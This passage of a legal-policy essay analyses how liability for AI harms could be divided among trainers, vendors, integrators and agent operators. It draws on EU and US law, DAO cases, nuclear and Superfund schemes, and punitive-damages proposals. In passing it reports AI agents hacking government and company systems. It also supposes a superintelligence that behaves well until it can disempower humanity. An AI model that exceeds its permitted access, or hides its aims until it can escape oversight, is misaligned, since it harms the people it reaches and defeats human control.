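| Several | Protects contributors, but victims lose any unpaid share | Victims lose the share of any firm that can't pay | Victims may need thousands of small payments |
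| Acting in concert | Covers the initiator and contributors who knowingly gave substantial help | Covers vendors that knowingly gave special help | Rarely fits, since the operators have no common plan |
| Alternative | Doesn't fit, since everyone contributed | Helps if one careless vendor's model failed and nobody can tell which | Helps if the culprit is one of a few careless operators |
| Market-share | Doesn't fit, since the product's source is known | Rarely needed, since the integrator is known | Possible if the agents carry nearly the same risk |

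### A $100 million loss

Suppose an initiator starts a training run, 1,000 contributors train the model together, someone publishes the weights, and an integrator builds them into a system that causes a $100 million loss. A court finds everyone liable and assigns 40% of the loss to the initiator, 25% to the publisher, 20% to the integrator and 15% to the contributors as a group, or $15,000 each. The initiator, which owes $40 million, is insolvent.

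Under several liability, the victims recover $60 million but not the initiator's $40 million. Texas's 50% rule would give the same result, because nobody was more than half responsible.

Another option is to spread the missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares, as the Uniform Comparative Fault Act, a model law from 1977, recommends. Everyone else's payment rises by two-thirds. The publisher pays $41.7 million, the integrator $33.3 million and each contributor $25,000. The victims recover everything, but the contributors' payments rise quickly if other large parties can't pay either:

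| Who can pay | Victims recover under several liability | Each contributor pays if others cover missing shares |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $100 million | $15,000 |
| Everyone except the initiator | $60 million | $25,000 |
| The integrator and contributors | $35 million | $42,857 |
| Only the contributors | $15 million | $100,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the victims could seek the full $100 million from any one contributor. They would more likely sue the publisher or integrator, since few individuals have that much money. But a contributor with a house or savings might still be worth suing, and would then have to seek reimbursement from the 999 others and the two firms. That risk would probably discourage people with assets from joining even a harmless project, while people without assets could ignore it.

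A mixed rule would be better for this example. The court could make every party with at least 10% of the responsibility jointly liable for the large parties' shares, and leave the small contributors severally liable. The publisher and integrator would cover the initiator's $40 million, raising their payments to about $47.2 million and $37.8 million. The victims would recover everything, and each small contributor would pay only $15,000. However, the rule would fail if all the large parties were insolvent or anonymous, and a large contributor could avoid joint liability by splitting into entities that are each below 10%.

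### How to measure each party's share

A court would have to work out the percentages that the example assumes. Under the Restatement, juries consider how risky each party's conduct was and how closely it was connected to the harm. Four more specific measures could guide them.

*Compute supplied* is fairly easy to record and works well for dividing a share among the 1,000 contributors, but it works badly for dividing liability between different roles. An initiator who wrote the software but supplied no chips would owe nothing, as would an integrator who trained nothing. It could also make people liable for work that never affected the model, such as the participants' updates that Covenant-72B's validator rejected.

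Dividing liability by *profit* puts the cost on those who benefited and can probably pay. A company that sold access to the system would owe more than a volunteer. But someone who gave away dangerous weights would owe nothing, and a company could reduce its share by moving its profits to an affiliate.

Dividing liability by *control* places it on those who could most easily have prevented the harm. This approach fits the initiator, who chose the size of the run, and the integrator, who could test and shut down the whole system. Its main weakness is that it rewards people for giving up control, as Tornado Cash's developers did with the service's main contracts. A court could discourage this by asking how much control a party could reasonably have kept.

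The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, measures how much each party adds to what a group can do. Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez proposed in 2016 that courts use it to divide damages. Suppose a harmful system needs an orchestrator, O, and either of two interchangeable models, A and B. The calculation considers every order in which the three could join and finds whose arrival first makes the harm possible:

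| Order of joining | Whose arrival makes the harm possible |
|---|---|
| O, A, B | A |
| O, B, A | B |
| A, O, B | O |
| B, O, A | O |
| A, B, O | O |
| B, A, O | O |

The orchestrator completes the system in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each model completes it in one, so each has a share of 1/6. Neither model passes the "but for" test, since the other could have replaced it, but both still receive a share. For a $100 million loss, the orchestrator's developer would owe about $66.7 million and each model's vendor about $16.7 million.

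For any number of parties *n*, party *i*'s value is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here S is any group that doesn't include party *i*, |S| is its number of members, and v(S) is the harm the group could have caused. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group joins before party *i*, and the second is the harm party *i* adds. The sum runs over every such group.

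This measure is most useful in the combination case, because an expert can remove one model at a time and test what the remaining system can do. It also reflects how easily an integrator could replace a vendor. If a system includes ten interchangeable models, the orchestrator's share rises to 10/11, or about 91%, and each model's falls to about 0.9%. A court would have to count only models that were part of the system, or it would assign liability to vendors that had nothing to do with it.

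The Shapley value gives less sensible results in the training case. Suppose the initiator is indispensable and 900 of the 1,000 contributors would have been enough. The initiator's share is about 10%. If 500 would have been enough, its share is about 50%, and if the run needed all 1,000, its share is 0.1%, the same as each contributor's. The initiator planned the whole run in every case, so its blame hardly changes. The Shapley value measures causal importance, so a court would still need to adjust the shares for what each party knew and could control.

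### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. EU countries had until that date to write the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's parliament had not yet received a bill.

The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it treats software, including AI systems that customers use over the internet, as a product. The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the link or both, the court must presume them if the claimant shows they are likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain an AI system's inner workings, and the defendant can contest any presumption.

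In the combination case, an integrator that sells the system under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product. It is also liable for defective components it chose to include. The vendor of a defective model is liable too if the defect made the whole system defective. When two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, and whoever pays can seek reimbursement under national law. An integrator can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company, but such an agreement doesn't limit what victims can claim.

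A vendor has a defence if the danger came from the integrator's design. If three ordinary models became superintelligent only in combination, it is possible that none was defective on its own. The defence would then leave only the integrator liable.

Contributors in the training case also have strong defences. Each might count as a manufacturer for helping to develop the model, but a manufacturer isn't liable if it proves it didn't put the product on the market or into service. Liability would therefore fall mainly on whoever released or sold the model.

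The directive doesn't apply to a model released as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity. If a company later builds that model into a commercial product, the company is liable under the directive for the model's defects, but the original developer isn't. In the $100 million example, the company could owe the entire loss, if all of it is damage the directive covers.

It is less clear how the exemption applies to companies that publish weights. Supplying a product for free can still be a commercial activity. Moonshot AI sells services based on the models it publishes, so a court might well treat its releases as commercial. The directive also doesn't mention weights. It excludes "the mere source code of software" because it treats source code as information, so courts would have to decide whether a file of weights is more like source code or a working program.

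In the population case, people who merely run agents aren't manufacturers. A business can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product and then puts it on the market or into service. Unless product safety rules set a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen, and adds to or alters the danger. This test could cover a business that removed a model's safeguards, even if doing so took less compute than the European Commission's threshold for modifiers.

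Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people are likely to use with the one in question. A victim might therefore argue that agent software was defective because its developer should have expected many copies to become dangerous together. The victim would still have to link the harm to a particular developer's product.

The directive also partly addresses accountability gaps. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can claim from the importer. If they can't identify any responsible business in the EU, they can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier. The distributor becomes liable if it does neither within a month. This gives distributors of AI products a reason to find out where the products came from, but it does little about weights that strangers copy from one another.

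### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Financial loss alone doesn't qualify. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear the losses that its AI agent causes. If a superintelligent system emptied bank accounts or crashed a stock market, the directive wouldn't cover most of the damage.

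Manufacturers can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may limit this defence. The defence could be important for the first superintelligence, whose behaviour might surprise everyone. But the directive's introduction says that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes.

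Products that reached the market by 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. That includes open-weight models already in circulation, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A substantially modified version that someone releases commercially after that date would fall under the new rules.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. In some cases, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what an AI system did. The proposal covered users as well as developers, so it might have helped victims in the population case more than the product rules do. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for new liability legislation,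 while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough.

Part of that debate concerns harm during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members saw gaps in the protection of people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. The product directive applies once a product reaches the market or enters service, and it is uncertain whether an internal test counts as either. The same question would arise if a jointly trained model did damage before anyone released it.

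### American cases and bills

American courts can already apply ordinary product law to AI suppliers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had become attached to a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal court let claims proceed against both the company that ran the chatbot and Google, which she accused of supplying a component and knowingly helping the company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case didn't establish whether Google was liable. Still, the ruling suggests that vendors in the combination case can't count on an early dismissal.

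The AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*), which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create a federal right to sue. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about a product, and strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous defects. A *deployer*, the bill's term for anyone who uses or operates an AI system, would be liable as a developer only after substantially modifying the system or deliberately misusing it in a way that causes harm.

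However, if the developer is insolvent, outside the court's reach or otherwise unable to answer for the harm, the deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed. In the $100 million example, the integrator might have to cover the initiator's $40 million as well as its own $20 million. It could seek reimbursement from the initiator, but an insolvent initiator could repay little.

This exception assumes one developer. The integrator could ask to be dismissed from the case if "the developer" was present and able to pay. The bill doesn't settle whether, among 1,000 contributors, one solvent developer in court would be enough or all of them would have to be there.

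The exception could be especially harsh in the population case, because a person who runs an agent for private purposes also counts as a deployer. If the foreign developer of an open-weight model ignored an American lawsuit, one operator might owe as much as the developer would have. To prevent this, the bill would require foreign developers to appoint a representative in the United States before making a system available there. That works only if developers comply, and copies of the weights would remain in use if they didn't.

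The bill is also unclear about how to divide the loss. When a developer and a deployer both contribute, each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". Joint and several liability normally makes a defendant liable for more than its own portion, so a court might read this as imposing only several liability.

In 2026, U.S. Senator Marsha Blackburn put almost the same rules into a much larger draft, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*. Its definition of harm includes financial loss and damage to reputation, so it would cover much that the EU directive leaves out. The draft omits a clause in Durbin's bill that lets states adopt stronger protections.

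Lawmakers made several proposals in autumn 2026, after AI agents had broken into government systems and those of outside companies. A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats were preparing liability legislation for January 2027, when they take control of Congress (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

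The proposal most relevant to agents, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would make both developers and operators liable for hacking by agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley wanted developers to answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. At a hearing on the subject, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to go further and make developers strictly liable.

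The choice between these standards would matter more to small contributors than to large companies. Someone who lent one chip to a network, or ran one agent with its default settings, would rarely have been reckless. Under strict liability, taking care would be no defence, so a legislature that adopted that standard would need to decide whether a small contributor counts as a developer.

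## Making one party answer for the whole

Rules for dividing a loss work only if victims can find defendants who can pay. When nobody has come forward, the law can sometimes create a responsible party. A court can treat a loose online group as an organisation that people can sue. A legislature can direct all liability to one licensed operator, as nuclear law does, or require registration and insurance before anyone runs a system. These approaches work better for a group with a recognisable centre than for 50,000 strangers. Victims can't collect much under any of them if the loss is larger than anyone's wealth.

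### Online groups in court

American courts have already dealt with software that many people control together, in cases about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). Members of a DAO vote with digital tokens on what its smart contracts should do. Anyone can usually buy the tokens, and members may never learn one another's names. Many DAOs have not registered as companies, so courts have had to decide whether they are entities that can be sued.

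The first of these cases began with bZeroX, a company that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021, it handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, whose token holders could change the code and pause trading. The founders were, in effect, trying to create an incapacitation gap. One of them, Kyle Kistner, said publicly that they would then be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply, because they had "given it all to the community".

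The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, sued Ooki DAO for trading without registration and failing to check customers' identities. In *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the DAO was an *unincorporated association*, a group that people join for a common purpose without forming a company. The DAO could therefore be held liable, because the law it had broken applies to any "person" and counts associations as persons. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned further violations and ordered the removal of the DAO's website. The judge thought removing the website might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

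Nobody defended the DAO in court. Anyone who did risked becoming personally liable, according to Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*. The judge assumed that the regulator's factual claims were true, as courts do when a defendant doesn't appear, and entered a default judgment. Such a judgment has limited value as a precedent, according to the same article.

The CFTC defined the Ooki DAO's members as the token holders who had voted, according to Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023). Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, objected in 2022 that this would discourage people from taking part in governance. The same rule would work badly for AI, because someone who voted to make a jointly owned model safer could become liable, while an owner who ignored the vote would not.

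A second case concerned the same DAO under its earlier name, bZx. In November 2021, a hacker sent one of its developers a Word document containing malware, obtained the developer's private key and stole about $55 million of customers' cryptocurrency. Nineteen customers who had lost a total of $1.7 million sued for negligence. They alleged that the DAO's compensation plan would take thousands of years to repay them.

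In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California ruled that the DAO could plausibly be a general partnership. Under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership whether or not they intend to, and each partner can be liable for all of its debts. The court treated every token holder as a partner, which is a wider test than the CFTC's. It let the claims proceed against Kistner and two investment companies, but dismissed those against two of the founders' companies because the customers hadn't alleged that either company held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits. The parties settled in August 2023 (Christopher, 2025, *Suing a DAO*), so no trial tested the theory.

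The third case, *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, involved a much larger business. Lido pools customers' deposits of ether, Ethereum's currency, uses them to help run the Ethereum network and keeps part of the rewards. Andrew Samuels bought about 132 Lido tokens in 2023 and sold them at a loss that Christopher estimates at about $70. He sued the DAO and four investment firms for selling unregistered securities. Lido's token holders formed a company to argue that the DAO was only software.

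The court rejected that argument in November 2024. Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, quotes its finding that Lido's alleged actions were those of "an entity run by people", about 70 of them employees. The court found that three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were plausibly partners because they had taken part in Lido's governance. It dismissed the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels hadn't alleged that the firm took part, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025). Goldman doubts that courts can easily separate partners from other token holders, since every token carries a vote.

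These rulings came early in the case or without opposition from the DAO. As of September 2025, no court had decided on the merits that a DAO can be sued, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sue Or Be Sued* (2025). DL News reported that evidence could still show the investors in *Samuels* weren't partners.

The cases show that a lawsuit can start even if a DAO's members are anonymous. In *Samuels*, the judge declared in June 2024 that Lido had received the lawsuit, and the claimant's side posted a *Notice of Court Order and First Amended Complaint in Samuels v. Lido DAO* on the DAO's forum. To collect money, though, the claimant still has to identify a member who has some. Christopher studied 11 lawsuits and found that people suing large DAOs mostly pursue the richest investors. In a similar case against Compound DAO, claimants alleged that nine people controlled more than half of the tokens,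 so a DAO that looks dispersed may be controlled by a few people.

### Whether lending a computer makes someone a partner

The *Sarcuni* court looked for three signs of a partnership: a right to take part in management, a share of profits and losses, and a contribution of money, property or services. Participants in the Covenant-72B run clearly contributed, but the evidence for the other two signs is much weaker. Their tokens look more like payment for a service than a share of profits, and the participants had no vote on Covenant AI's main decisions. They therefore resemble paid suppliers more than voting token holders.

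The answer could be different for the networks that Long proposes, in which people would own the model in proportion to the compute they supplied. If they also voted on how to run it and divided the income, they would meet all three tests. Even a rule that let 100 of the 1,000 owners pause the system would give them a larger part in management, and so a greater risk of personal liability. A legislature that wanted such safeguards could provide that voting to pause a system doesn't make anyone a partner.

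A volunteer run that earns nothing isn't a business for profit, so it can't be a partnership. It might still be an unincorporated association, which a court could order to stop. But in California, members of a nonprofit association don't owe its debts merely because they belong to it, so victims might win a judgment against a group with no assets.

Partnership law adds little in the other two cases. The integrator in the combination case is already a company, and vendors that sell it access for a fee aren't its co-owners. The 50,000 operators in the population case have no common business, treasury or vote. If their agents traded through a marketplace run by a DAO, the DAO's token holders might be partners in the marketplace, but the operators would only be customers.

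The threat of partnership liability gives members a strong reason to register a company, which usually limits each member's loss to what they invested. Wyoming, Tennessee, Utah and Vermont let DAOs register. Registration would give a regulator a named company to hold responsible, but it might help victims less, because the company could own very little. Anonymous members and those abroad have less reason to register, since an American court would struggle to reach their assets.

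### One licensed party

Under the main international conventions on nuclear liability, only a plant's operator is liable to the victims of an accident, even if a supplier's faulty part caused it. Lawyers call this *channelling*. Victims don't have to work out which of many companies was at fault, and suppliers can work without buying their own insurance against a nuclear disaster.

The United States reaches a similar result through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a supplier can still be legally liable, but the operator's cover pays on its behalf. The money comes in two layers:

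1. Each large nuclear power plant carries $500 million of private insurance.
2. If the loss is greater, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, including a 5% surcharge that can go towards claims and legal costs.

With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is:

$500 million + 95 × $166 million ≈ $16.3 billion

The Act caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything more. In 2024, Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

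The second layer gives operators a financial interest in one another's safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, they founded an institute that inspects plants across the industry. A similar pool might suit the largest AI companies, which also know more about one another's technology than a regulator does. Ten companies could match the reactors' second layer if each promised about $1.6 billion.

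The natural party to license is the initiator in the training case and the integrator in the combination case. Each would have good reason to test the whole system, because it would pay for that system's failures. Contributors and vendors would not be liable, which is sensible for someone who lent one chip but less so for a vendor that ignored a known defect. The integrator could partly correct this with contracts that require vendors to test their models and repay losses they cause.

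The population case has no equivalent of a plant operator. A law could make the developer that published the weights liable, which would encourage careful testing but make the developer pay for harm involving harnesses it had never seen. Many developers would probably stop publishing capable models. If the agents hire one another through a marketplace, the law could instead make the company that runs it liable. That company could at least monitor and pause their dealings.

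Channelling fails if the chosen party has no money, as with the insolvent initiator in the $100 million example, so it depends on insurance. It also depends on people applying for a licence. An initiator could avoid this by starting a training run from another country without telling anyone, whereas nobody can build a power reactor unnoticed or quickly move one abroad.

Even a well-funded scheme may be too small. In 2023, Japan's government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima disaster would reach about 9.2 trillion yen (more than $60 billion), roughly four times what the American scheme could pay. A cap on operators' liability also weakens their incentive to prevent the largest accidents, because someone else would pay for damage above the cap.

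### Liability along the whole chain

The US Superfund law of 1980, which funds the cleanup of toxic waste, takes nearly the opposite approach. It makes four groups liable, and each has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Liable under Superfund | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| The site's present owner or operator | Whoever owns or runs the machines now |
| Its owner or operator when the waste arrived | Whoever owned or ran them when the harm occurred |
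| Anyone who arranged for the disposal | Someone who commissioned a training run or gave agents a harmful task |
| Transporters that chose the site | A firm that chose where to send the weights |

The government doesn't have to prove that any of these parties was careless, and it can demand the full cost from one of them unless that party shows a reasonable basis for dividing it. A similar law for AI would cover the initiator and the 1,000 computer owners in the training case, the integrator in the combination case, and operators whose machines took part in the population case. It probably wouldn't cover the storage company that carried Covenant-72B's updates, because the company didn't choose where they went.

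Such a law might not reach developers who publish weights unless it named them. In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that Shell had not "arranged" for disposal by selling a pesticide to a distributor. Shell knew that some of the pesticide spilled during delivery, but the Court held that this knowledge wasn't enough because Shell hadn't intended to dispose of anything. A developer who knows that a few strangers will misuse its model is in a similar position.

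Superfund gives everyone in the chain a reason to be careful about whom they deal with. It has also led to long and expensive disputes over who owes what, often involving parties that sent very little waste. In 2002, Congress exempted many parties that had sent less than 110 gallons of liquid or 200 pounds of solid material to an older site. An AI law could similarly exempt those who contribute small amounts of compute, but if 1,000 contributors each supplied an equal share, they might all be exempt.

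When no responsible party can pay, the government can draw on a trust fund financed by taxes on oil and chemicals. Congress let those taxes lapse in 1995 and restored them only in 2021 and 2022. In the meantime, general taxpayers covered much more of the cost.

### Registration, insurance and common funds

Registration can create a defendant before any harm occurs. In 2026, the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel and colleagues proposed the *Algorithmic Corporation* (A-corp), a registered entity that people would own and AI agents would run (cited in Hu and Rong). The A-corp could hold property, make contracts and appear in court. Victims would sue the A-corp behind an agent, so they wouldn't have to prove which of many identical copies had acted.

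The A-corp would also own the computing power its agents need. Arbel and colleagues expect this to give the agents in charge a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since others might waste those resources or lose them in a lawsuit. Each A-corp would then behave more like a single party that responds to the threat of liability. This prediction about how future agents will behave could be wrong.

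An A-corp would help most with an agent that pays for itself. The owner would be on record, and a court could seize the agent's money and computers even if the owner had lost control of it. In the training case, an A-corp could own the finished model and give contributors shares, so they would risk only their investment. An A-corp would add little in the combination case, where the integrator is already a company. In the population case, 50,000 operators might own 50,000 A-corps. Each A-corp would be liable for its own agents, but a victim would still have to show which of them had contributed to a joint harm.

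An operator could also abuse limited liability by putting each risky agent into a separate A-corp with $100 in its account. A law could prevent this by requiring each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of capital or insurance.

Compulsory insurance gives private insurers a reason to check what operators do. An insurer could charge more if the operator had removed an agent's standard safeguards, and refuse to cover a training run without independent tests. Motor insurance encourages safer driving in the same way, but car accidents mostly happen independently, while agents that run on the same weights can fail together. Suppose 50,000 operators each have $1 million of cover, and insurers expect 1% of them to claim the full amount in a year, for a total of $500 million. If one flaw affected every agent, the claims could reach $50 billion.

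A common fund could compensate victims of agents that nobody can trace. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau uses a levy on all motor insurers to compensate people injured by uninsured or unidentified drivers. Governments could pay for an AI fund by taxing developers, cloud firms or chip sales. If everyone paid the same rate, careful companies would subsidise careless ones, so the levy should rise with the risk. The fund would also need the right to recover its money from the culprit if investigators later found one.

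Oil shipping rules suggest a partial solution to the problem of foreign defendants. Countries that have joined the main international convention on oil pollution liability must require insurance for any tanker that enters their ports carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil, whatever flag it flies. Cloud firms could similarly refuse to run uninsured AI agents or training jobs, though operators could still buy their own machines or rent them abroad.

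The table shows whom each approach would make responsible.

| Approach | Training case | Combination case | Population case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Contributors who vote and share profits | Usually only the integrator, as a company | Usually nobody |
| Channelling | Initiator | Integrator | Developer or marketplace |
| Superfund-style liability | Initiator and larger contributors | Integrator, and vendors if the law names them | Operators, and the developer if the law names it |
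| A-corp | The A-corp that owns the model | The integrator's company | Each operator's A-corp |
| Compulsory insurance | Initiator's insurer | Integrator's insurer | Each operator's insurer |
| Common fund | Whoever pays the levy | Whoever pays the levy | Whoever pays the levy |

### Damages for a catastrophe that hasn't happened

Under all these arrangements, the liable party can pay only a limited amount. A company worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $50 billion of harm or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent the larger harm than the smaller one. Economists call such a defendant *judgment-proof* for the part it can't pay.

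In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed making companies pay for that risk when they cause a smaller accident. If the accident shows that a system could also have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for having taken that chance. Punitive damages normally punish malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. In a simple version, the amount is:

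D = (q × L) / p

Here q is the chance of the catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and p is the chance of a smaller accident that leads to a payable claim. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident that leads to such a claim. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $1 billion, and dividing it by the 10% chance of a claim gives the punitive damages, which would be $10 billion.

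Before releasing the system, the company would then expect to pay $1.01 billion (10% of $10.1 billion), which equals the total expected harm. A $200 million safeguard that halved both risks would reduce that expected payment by about $505 million. If the company owed only ordinary damages and paid nothing after a catastrophe, the safeguard would reduce its expected payment by only $5 million.

American law would make such an award difficult. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional, and this one is 100 times the ordinary damages. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also held that juries can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the case. Some states prohibit insurance for punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to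 change that rule before insurers could cover them.

The calculation also depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.001% and another at 1%, the award in the example would be either $100 million or $100 billion. A jury would have to choose between the two estimates with no past catastrophe to guide it.

Weil's proposal suits an integrator or a large developer better than a loose group. A plaintiff could collect little of a $10 billion award from a contributor who lent one chip or an operator with $50,000 in savings. Courts could make a licensed initiator or an insured developer pay instead, but only if an earlier law had required the license or insurance.

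A more serious objection is that the proposal works only if smaller accidents come first. The rarer those accidents are, the larger the damages in each case have to be. If the chance of a payable accident were 0.1% instead of 10%, the award would be $1 trillion, which no company or insurer could pay. A superintelligence that behaved well until it could disempower humanity would cause no smaller accidents, so there would be no case in which to award damages.

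After an extreme catastrophe, there might be no surviving victims to bring a claim, no working court and no defendant able to pay. A developer who understood this would have little financial reason to prevent such a catastrophe, however high the law set the damages. Some developers might also accept the risk because they expected enormous gains or believed that their system was safe. To influence them, a government would have to act before the system ran, for example by refusing a licence, limiting compute or ordering a pause.
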